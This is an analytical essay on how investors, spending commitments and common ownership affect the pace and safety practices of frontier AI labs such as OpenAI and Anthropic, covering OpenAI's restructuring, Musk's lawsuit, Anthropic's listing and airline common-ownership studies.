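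By then OpenAI had given up the most contested part of the plan. On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies".

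His argument has some merit, since a company that expects strong competition is less likely to earn profits above the caps. But if such profits were unlikely, keeping the caps would have cost investors very little, and investors evidently thought the chance of earning them was worth something.

Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 on conditions. They secured the safety powers described in the previous section and specified that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the nonprofit to approve any new class of shares that can vote on directors, and to give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Senior executives must be available to meet the California office every quarter.

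Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the original proposal and the result. The main differences are these:

| | Before October 2025 | Proposed in December 2024 | Adopted in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the board and can halt releases |
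| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth 9–19% of the company | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

The regulators secured control for the nonprofit, and the investors got ordinary shares. OpenAI received the full $40 billion. The investors kept paying when OpenAI restored the nonprofit's control, which suggests that they cared more about how much they could earn than about who appointed the board.

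They did gain one new power over directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, although only the nonprofit can choose the replacements. The nonprofit held 26% at the start, so the other shareholders, with 74%, could reach two-thirds without it only if almost all of them agreed.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably one attempt to do so, but it was reversed after five days and so does little to weaken Weissman's argument.

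### What Microsoft got, and what the caps were worth

OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered the restructuring. After the negotiations, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, with no cap on its return.

The new deal also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which bears on safety. Under the old contracts, those rights would have ended once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The board could then have kept the most powerful systems off the market without breaking a promise to its largest investor. Microsoft's rights now continue past that point, although those covering confidential research methods still end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever is first (Fortune, 2025). In return,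 Microsoft gave up its exclusive claim to OpenAI's cloud business, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from it.

How much did the nonprofit lose with the caps? OpenAI has not disclosed them in full. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that all the caps together came to about $272 billion. On that figure, and ignoring later share issues, the nonprofit would receive:

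| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | With the caps | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | about $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is worth less than about $370 billion, the break-even point, and worse if it is worth more. OpenAI's valuation at the time was $500 billion. If other investors' caps also grew by 20% a year, the break-even point would be higher and the nonprofit's loss smaller. But because OpenAI might transform the world economy, most of the value of the nonprofit's claim came from outcomes in which the company became extremely valuable.

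The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution when judging whether a model was safe to release. The temptation may be weaker than that, because the number of shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra. Delaying a release by a few months in 2027 would affect the warrant only if OpenAI permanently lost its place in the market as a result.

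The Foundation's 26% stake has a more immediate effect, because the Foundation can halt a release and now loses money when the share price falls. Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), because the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation can spend on charity. The Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The old nonprofit also had a financial interest in OpenAI, but that interest paid off mainly if profits became enormous.

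### Musk's lawsuit

Most of the emails and testimony about these events became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. He argued that they had turned a charity to which he had given $38 million into a way to enrich themselves. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk was not a neutral critic of investors, since he owned a competitor. Sutskever also testified that in 2017 Musk had been willing to make OpenAI a for-profit company if he got control and most of the financial interest.

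The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found, after deliberating for about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. His three claims had cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury decided that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. Musk promised to appeal.

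The court therefore never ruled on whether investors had pulled OpenAI away from its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in 2023 and 2025 without properly checking what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyers responded that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of the mission it lacked the money to pursue. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

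Nadella said that Microsoft took a large risk on a lab that no one else would fund, and that it could have earned nothing in return. He also acknowledged that Microsoft could place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions that affected how Microsoft sold the technology.

Several witnesses thought OpenAI had become less careful. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on its preparations for AGI, saw it shift from research towards products, and she worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less experience with safety than those they replaced. According to California Insider, Nadella told the court that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" for the board because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, and it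 dissolved Campbell's team later that year.

This is a plausible way for an investor to have weakened safety oversight, but nobody showed that different directors would have kept the two teams, or that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to close them. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If true, this was a serious failure by management, but published accounts of the trial do not connect it to any investor's request.

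The testimony was also overwhelmingly about Microsoft. Venture firms had put in less money and had no comparable contracts, and far less of their correspondence became public. The best evidence that they had influence over OpenAI in 2023 is Khosla's public offer to back Altman elsewhere and Thrive's unfinished share purchase. In both cases, that influence came from money they had not yet spent.

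## Spending commitments, the next funding round and the pressure to release

A lab can also put pressure on itself by promising to spend much more than it has. Critics describe a cycle in which a lab commits to buying computing power long before it has the revenue to pay for it. The lab must then grow very fast or raise more capital, and new models help with both. Each success encourages it to commit to more computing power.

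Suppose a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue commits to buying $20 billion of computing next year and expects to spend another $5 billion on everything else. It makes $5 billion if revenue triples but loses $5 billion if revenue only doubles. If a late model holds growth to 50%, the lab loses $10 billion and has to ask investors for money just after missing its forecast. The spending commitment would therefore give managers a reason to release the model on time even if investors never set a deadline.

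Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. But many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending or leave.

### What the labs have promised to pay

By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion before its listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The largest commitments are to Broadcom (about $161 billion of equipment leases), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). SpaceX also owns xAI, so Anthropic will pay a direct competitor about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

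Anthropic can get out of some of its spending commitments. According to a draft of its S-1, it could leave the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, Inc. Russia reports, citing Reuters. It owes at least $417 billion however its business performs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is a little under half of the total, though contracts signed since could have raised it.

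OpenAI's plans were even larger relative to its sales. In late 2025 it had cloud commitments of $1.4 trillion and annualised revenue of $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect a smaller total of about $600 billion by 2030. Because OpenAI has not published its S-1, outsiders can't tell how much of either figure it must pay.

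| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments | $895 billion | $1.4 trillion in late 2025 |
| Owed whatever happens | At least $417 billion | Undisclosed |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Yearly revenue at the latest reported pace | $68 billion | About $40 billion |
| Revenue from the five largest customers | About 25% | Undisclosed |

Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers. Two customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together supplied a quarter, and none supplied more than 10%, according to Financial Express. OpenAI sells to hundreds of millions of individual ChatGPT users, so it is probably less exposed to the loss of any one customer.

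The cycle fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI lost about three times its revenue in 2025, and it was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028. With losses that large, it needs to keep investors' confidence for years.

OpenAI has not always put quick revenue first. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and OpenAI paused work on advertising and shopping tools to improve ChatGPT. A company desperate for cash would presumably have hurried the advertising. Rivalry with Google is a simpler explanation for the decision than a need for cash, although a lab that falls behind Google will also find it harder to raise its next round.

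### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its models. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. Some of the money they invest comes back to them when Anthropic buys their computing power.

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when stated conditions are met. It also agreed to lend more as it meets milestones for delivering computing to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. Anthropic's credit therefore grows with its computing, which suits a company that intends to keep expanding.

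These suppliers have mixed interests in whether the labs race. Anthropic must pay Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, so Amazon loses little as a supplier if a model is delayed by three months. It has more to lose as a shareholder, since its stake was worth about $159 billion at the listing price. If we assume for illustration that Amazon keeps 30% of the $110 billion contract as profit, it earns $33 billion over ten years. A 21% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of its stake by about the same amount. Amazon should therefore fear a serious accident at Anthropic more than a late release.

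A supplier with a large stake in its customer also has a reason to be lenient. If Amazon bankrupted the company over a late payment, it would put its own $159 billion of shares at risk. Broadcom has less reason to be lenient, since it bought only part of the $26 billion private share sale and expects $161 billion in lease payments.

But these suppliers benefit from rising valuations long before they sell any shares. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its Anthropic stake, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. The International Monetary Fund worries that if AI disappoints, share prices could fall while debts become harder to repay and the labs fail to make their promised payments. Many of the largest technology companies would lose in several ways at once if the labs' growth stalled.

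### Anthropic was not short of cash in 2026

Mowshowitz points out that by 30 June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had spent only $9.4 billion more than it had earned.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The net loss reported in headlines was much larger, at $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar liabilities. The notes entitled their holders to shares, so Anthropic had to record a loss under accounting rules as the shares became more valuable.

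Most of the cash was new, because the two big private rounds closed in February and May. But Anthropic had $20.3 billion even at the start of the year. Its computing and infrastructure cost about $18.8 billion over the next nine months, to judge from the increase reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It could have paid that bill from its existing savings without selling anything. **A shortage of cash did not force Anthropic's pace in 2026.**

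The new capital allowed Anthropic to commit to much more spending. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Suppliers would probably not have accepted commitments that large from a company with $20 billion in the bank.

Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, and its cash on hand was almost twice that amount. The listing then brought the company about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times, in addition to the proceeds of the private share sale.

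Anthropic's spending commitments look harder to meet after the first year. It owes $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, so its payments after the first year average about $116 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. Anthropic told investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

Anthropic may well meet its spending commitments. Shareholders hoping for a $2 trillion valuation were relying on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, and the commitments would take about 60% of that. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent over $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That would be bad for shareholders but far from ruinous. Still, the 2026 funding rounds removed the financial pressure only for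 that year, and they helped Anthropic take on obligations that it can meet only by growing until at least 2030.

### Does the revenue depend on new models?

Large bills put pressure on a lab to earn more, and Anthropic told investors in its draft S-1 that its existing models wouldn't be enough. It said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

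More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This doesn't prove that the revenue depended on new releases, because customers tend to move to the newest version, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nobody had released a better one.

Falling prices are stronger evidence. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the price of the same amount of AI work at the same level of performance had dropped 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September 2026, two months after OpenAI had cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%. If a lab stops improving its models, it soon has to compete with others that cost much less.

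Customers will still pay extra for the best model. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, freely downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic nonetheless received almost two-thirds of the spending.

Anthropic also has a reason to train new models quickly that doesn't depend on selling them. It says in the S-1 that using its models to build new ones speeds up innovation, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of making better AI. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A lab with such a plan could delay every public release and still race its rivals by training new models for internal use.

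Matt Murphy, who led Menlo Ventures' early investment in Anthropic, argues that a 20–30% slowdown in the improvement of frontier models would not change the economics of the labs or the market. In his view, current models are good enough for a great deal of work, and the constraint is the computing power to run them. Revenue can grow as more people use the models, make more requests and give AI agents longer tasks.

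Murphy has a financial interest, because talk of a slowdown could reduce the value of Menlo's $14 billion stake. He also said in a podcast that customers ultimately want the best product and that frontier intelligence is worth the price, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026). The two views are compatible if every lab slows down together, because customers could still buy the best model available, but a lab that slows down alone could lose customers to its rivals.

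Anthropic's third quarter offers some support to both sides. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Demand exceeded the computing Anthropic had booked, so it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which fits Murphy's account. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, which would mean that falling behind costs a lab money within months. Both explanations could be partly right, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

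Some commentators go further than Murphy and suggest that a slowdown could help the labs' business. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the labs may be sincere about "pacing", their word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, but that it would also be strategically useful to them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch. If they are right, faster development is not always in investors' interests.

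The timing of releases doesn't show whether funding pressure drives them. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and two more models in September, before publishing its S-1 in October and listing in November. Releases were so frequent that one would fall close to almost any funding event. Reuters reported that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was meant as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic filed confidentially to list in June, and that month it also suspended access to two of its most advanced models for several weeks.

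### Four decisions that critics cite

Better evidence would be a decision in which a lab gave up a precaution or a principle because it needed money. Critics often point to these four:

| Decision | Date | Nearest funding round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week | May 2024 | $6.6 billion, almost five months later |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | April 2025 | $40 billion, announced two weeks earlier |
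| Amodei tells staff that Anthropic will seek Gulf money | July 2025 | $13 billion, announced six weeks later |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause training | February 2026 | $30 billion, announced 12 days earlier |

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had to squeeze their tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had stressed its teams. It released the model on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference, so a wish to upstage Google explains the hurry at least as well as the need for money. A successful launch must have helped OpenAI raise funds that autumn, but nobody has shown that an investor asked for the date.

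In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the safeguards dangerous models need, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Its reasoning is defensible, because withholding a model does less good when people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But if every lab adopted such a clause, a release by the least careful lab could lead all the others to loosen their requirements.

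The pressure here comes from competitors, as OpenAI itself says. SoftBank had already agreed to lead the $40 billion round, so OpenAI didn't need the clause to win the deal, although part of the money still depended on OpenAI's restructuring. Investors may have contributed to that pressure indirectly by funding the rivals OpenAI was worried about.

Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment is the clearest case of a lab changing a policy because it wanted capital. The company had earlier refused money from Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote with regret that keeping bad people from ever benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote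 that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave these governments no influence over the company. Anthropic also needed the money more than it did a year later, since its operating loss in 2025 was over $8 billion, almost twice its revenue. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the round that September. The memo did not weaken any test or safeguard, but it shows that a lab's leader may give up a principle when he thinks his place at the frontier depends on it. That makes it more plausible that a leader could give up a safety rule for the same reason.

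**Anthropic's promise to pause.** From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In the new version, Anthropic promised more public reporting on risk and still allowed for a delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger of a catastrophe was significant.

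Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and could have afforded a pause better than ever before, which counts against the idea that it was short of money. Its $380 billion valuation may still have made it harder to promise investors that it might stop. Kaplan's explanation is also plausible, and it matches what the race models predict for a lab that expects its rivals to continue.

Anthropic did resist some financial pressure that month. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the defence secretary designated it a supply chain risk. Government contracts brought in less than 2% of its revenue, but Anthropic warned that the dispute could also affect commercial customers and partners.

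In all four cases, either the company or the timing of events points to pressure from rivals at least as clearly as to pressure from investors. The two explanations overlap, because a lab that falls behind its rivals also loses its appeal to investors. Only Amodei, in his memo, gives the need for capital as the reason.

### How much computing goes to safety

If financial pressure led labs to cut back on safety work, the computing they give it might fall, but very few figures exist. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing used for its AI research had gone to safety during a sample week in July. Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing must be smaller, because the total also includes the computing that serves customers.

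A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and the figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. The draft S-1 gave no amount for safety spending, but in it Anthropic told investors that the work is "resource-intensive", that its returns are unclear, and that it competes with computing and expensive staff for limited funds.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to a fast-growing number of customers at the time, and the need to serve them is one likely reason it broke this safety commitment. Managers might also have thought the team's research less promising than other uses of the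 chips.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are not comparable. OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing, which would be a small part of what it uses now, while Anthropic's figure is a share of one week's research.

Even a small share of a lab's computing can be a large amount. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. If safety research kept the same share, it had roughly four times as much to spend, and so did capabilities research. Whether that made the company safer depends on how fast the danger grows with capability, which Jensen and his co-authors found hard to estimate.

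## Investors who back rival labs and fund new ones

At least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026, according to PitchBook figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). That is about two-fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and a third of Anthropic's roughly 300. An investor who owns part of two rivals gains less when one beats the other, so in theory these shared investors could make the race between the labs less intense.

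### How the old rule broke down

Venture firms used to back one company in a new market and avoid funding its competitors. They took a large stake and a board seat, which let them see the company's plans, so funding a rival looked like a conflict of interest. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Each had a partner on the company's board.

The rule was already weakening in 2023, when Sound Ventures, the investment firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, wanted to back Anthropic. It had already invested in OpenAI, so it asked both companies' chief executives for permission, and both agreed. Later investors seem to have worried less about asking permission. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compared the new approach to buying an index fund.

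OpenAI tried to bring the rule back in October 2024. It asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five companies, as Hu, Tong and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) were developing large language models, while Perplexity and Glean made AI search tools. The request was not legally binding and did not cover investments that OpenAI's earlier backers had already made.

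It didn't work for long. S&P Global (2024) lists MGX, Altimeter, Nvidia and Microsoft among the investors in that round, and all four have since bought shares in Anthropic. Altimeter did so after describing OpenAI as its biggest bet ever. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, also owned part of xAI, which gave it stakes in three frontier labs.

By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money from many of the same investors. At least nine of the investors that Anthropic (2026) named in its $30 billion February round also appear in OpenAI's announcement of its March round. Two of them, MGX and D. E. Shaw Ventures, co-led both rounds.

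Some firms still refuse to back rival labs. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* reported in February 2026 that Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital had not invested in Anthropic. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, called his firm "serial monogamists".

Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, backs competing companies, both among labs and elsewhere. It has stakes in OpenAI, xAI and SSI. In 2025 its growth fund invested in Abridge, which makes software that writes up doctors' notes, although the firm already backed a competitor, Ambience Healthcare. Ben Horowitz met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm then co-led Ambience's next round, so both rivals received more money from their shared investor.

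### Why a shared owner might prefer a slower race

Suppose two labs can either pace themselves or rush. Rushing wins customers from a rival that is pacing itself, but if both rush, they spend heavily and neither gains. Their yearly profits are:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| A rushes, B paces | $14 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion |
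| Both rush | $6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |

If both labs are pacing and A starts to rush, an investor with 10% of A and no stake in B gains $400 million, while an investor with 10% of each lab loses $400 million, because B loses twice as much as A gains.

Economists describe this with a weight, λ, that a company puts on its rival's profits. λ is 0 if the two companies have entirely separate owners, and 1 if the company acts as though they had merged. Here A gives up $4 billion by holding back and saves B $8 billion, so A holds back if λ is above 0.5.

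An investor with unequal stakes may still want one lab to rush. In this example, an investor with 10% of lab A wants A to hold back only if they also own more than 5% of lab B. Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing, and its $50 billion commitment was worth about 6% of OpenAI at the March valuation. By the same reasoning, Amazon would want OpenAI to hold back and Anthropic to rush. Google would want DeepMind to rush, because it owns all of DeepMind and only 13.7% of Anthropic.

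The example also assumes that rushing reduces total profit. If A could earn $20 billion by rushing while B still earned $2 billion, the total would rise to $22 billion, and an investor with equal stakes would also want A to rush. AI might be that sort of market, since a better model can attract customers who were not using any lab's product.

Shared owners also have a safety reason for restraint, since a disaster at one lab could lower the value of all their stakes. In Gan's model, an investor who owned equal parts of all three labs and could direct them would be as willing to accept delay as a common rule would require, but no real investor is close to that position.

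### The airline study

Airlines are a good test of the theory because each route is a small market with public prices, and large fund managers often own shares in several airlines. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) followed US routes as the overlap between the airlines' owners changed. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

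Fund managers might have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise, so the paper includes a second test. BlackRock bought another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, in 2009, and airline shares were only a small part of what either company held. The deal therefore changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with fares. In the test, which used only that change, common ownership raised fares by an estimated 10–12%.

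Azar and colleagues suggest that airline managers may compete less hard when none of their big shareholders pushes them to, so fares could have risen without BlackRock asking anyone to raise them. The effect on fares came from each airline's largest shareholders, and it disappeared when the analysis assigned control to shareholders too small to have any.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that ownership did not explain the link between the original measure and fares. That measure combined the overlap in ownership with each airline's share of the route. The link survived when they used fake ownership data with the real market shares, but vanished when they used the real ownership data and tried to hold market shares fixed. It also weakened when they assumed that shareholders lost control of an airline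 during bankruptcy, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

The original team replied in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022) that the critics had not really held market shares fixed. For example, if two airlines share a route equally and one leaves, the critics' method sets the departing airline's share to zero but leaves the other's at 50%, so their measure changes even though ownership hasn't. With that corrected, ownership predicted fares more strongly than in the original study.

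The reply looks right about the arithmetic. The size of the effect is still uncertain and may depend on who the shared owners are. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) found that fares rose with shared ownership among airlines but fell with shared ownership between airlines and other industries. Shared ownership by the three biggest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares.

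That counts against the idea that diversified investors will slow AI down. A shareholder in many industries also owns companies that buy plane tickets, which may explain the lower fares. Andreessen Horowitz similarly has stakes in many software companies that buy AI and benefit when labs compete to offer better models at lower prices.

### Why lab investors may have little effect

Investors with small stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI have far less influence over them than BlackRock has over an airline. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq, among Anthropic's best-known backers, each hold only 1–2% of it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). Excluding SoftBank, the financial firms that joined OpenAI's March round together bought about 1% of the company, although some already held shares. Anthropic's founders can outvote all its public shareholders,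 and OpenAI's nonprofit chooses the company's directors.

The FTC, a US competition regulator, lists another condition in a note on common ownership. Shared owners' wishes must affect managers' pay, or managers have no reason to follow them. Anthropic's founders own a lot of Anthropic stock, so their wealth rises when Anthropic beats OpenAI. The idea that managers relax when nobody pushes them also fits airline executives better than AI lab founders.

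Closer evidence comes from venture capital itself. *Common ownership and innovation efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) found that venture firms with stakes in competing drug startups held back the one that had fallen behind, either by cutting its funding or by moving it to a different kind of drug. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of NEA, a venture firm that backed two companies testing obesity drugs. When Rhythm Pharmaceuticals reached the second phase of trials ahead of Intarcia, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

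Many of the startups (39%) shared a venture investor with a close competitor. Other investors often did not replace the missing money, and the effect on funding was stronger when the shared investor had a larger stake.

If AI investors behaved the same way, they would reduce the number of labs chasing the leader instead of asking every lab to slow down. That could still make the race safer, because in Armstrong's model a close rival forces the leader to cut corners. But a lab that lost one small shareholder in 2026 could easily find another.

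Shared investors can also carry secrets between rivals. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 years of data on startups making devices for minimally invasive surgery. A startup with one link to a competitor through a shared venture firm launched about 30% fewer products a year than a startup with no such links. Competitors also cited each other's patents four times as often after they began sharing an investor, which suggests that technical knowledge was leaking.

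Leaks through shared investors have mixed effects on a race. If an investor passes one lab's methods to a rival, the rival catches up and the leader has less room to be careful. If the investor reveals only how far each lab has got, pacing becomes easier, at least in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secret progress undermines it. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, expect shared investors to speed up technological progress by spreading knowledge and resources.

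Labs and investors try to limit leaks between rivals. OpenAI gives certain financial data only to backers who have invested above a set amount, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some firms assign different partners to competing investments. These precautions also make it harder for an investor in rival labs to coordinate between them.

Competition law is the last obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, even if they do so through a shared investor. It also limits when one person can sit on the boards of two competitors. An investor who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models together would need legal advice before approaching either lab, and a safety motive might not be a defence.

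### The new labs

Investors with shares in the leaders have also paid for new competitors. Here are four labs whose founders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with their position at the end of 2025:

| Company | Founders came mainly from | Main funding | What it set out to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | About $3 billion in two rounds | Safe superintelligence, with no products before it |
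| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion | Customisable AI, starting with a tool for adapting existing models |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion | Frontier models that anyone can download |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million | AI that helps to discover new materials |

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. By October it had raised about $1 billion on the strength of its promise alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024). SSI said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its investors accepted that, so venture funding doesn't always come with pressure to release products.

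A lab without products can still race, though. SSI planned to go straight to building the most powerful and dangerous kind of AI, and its backers would presumably like it to be first. OpenAI evidently saw SSI as a competitor, since it put SSI on its list only months after the company was founded.

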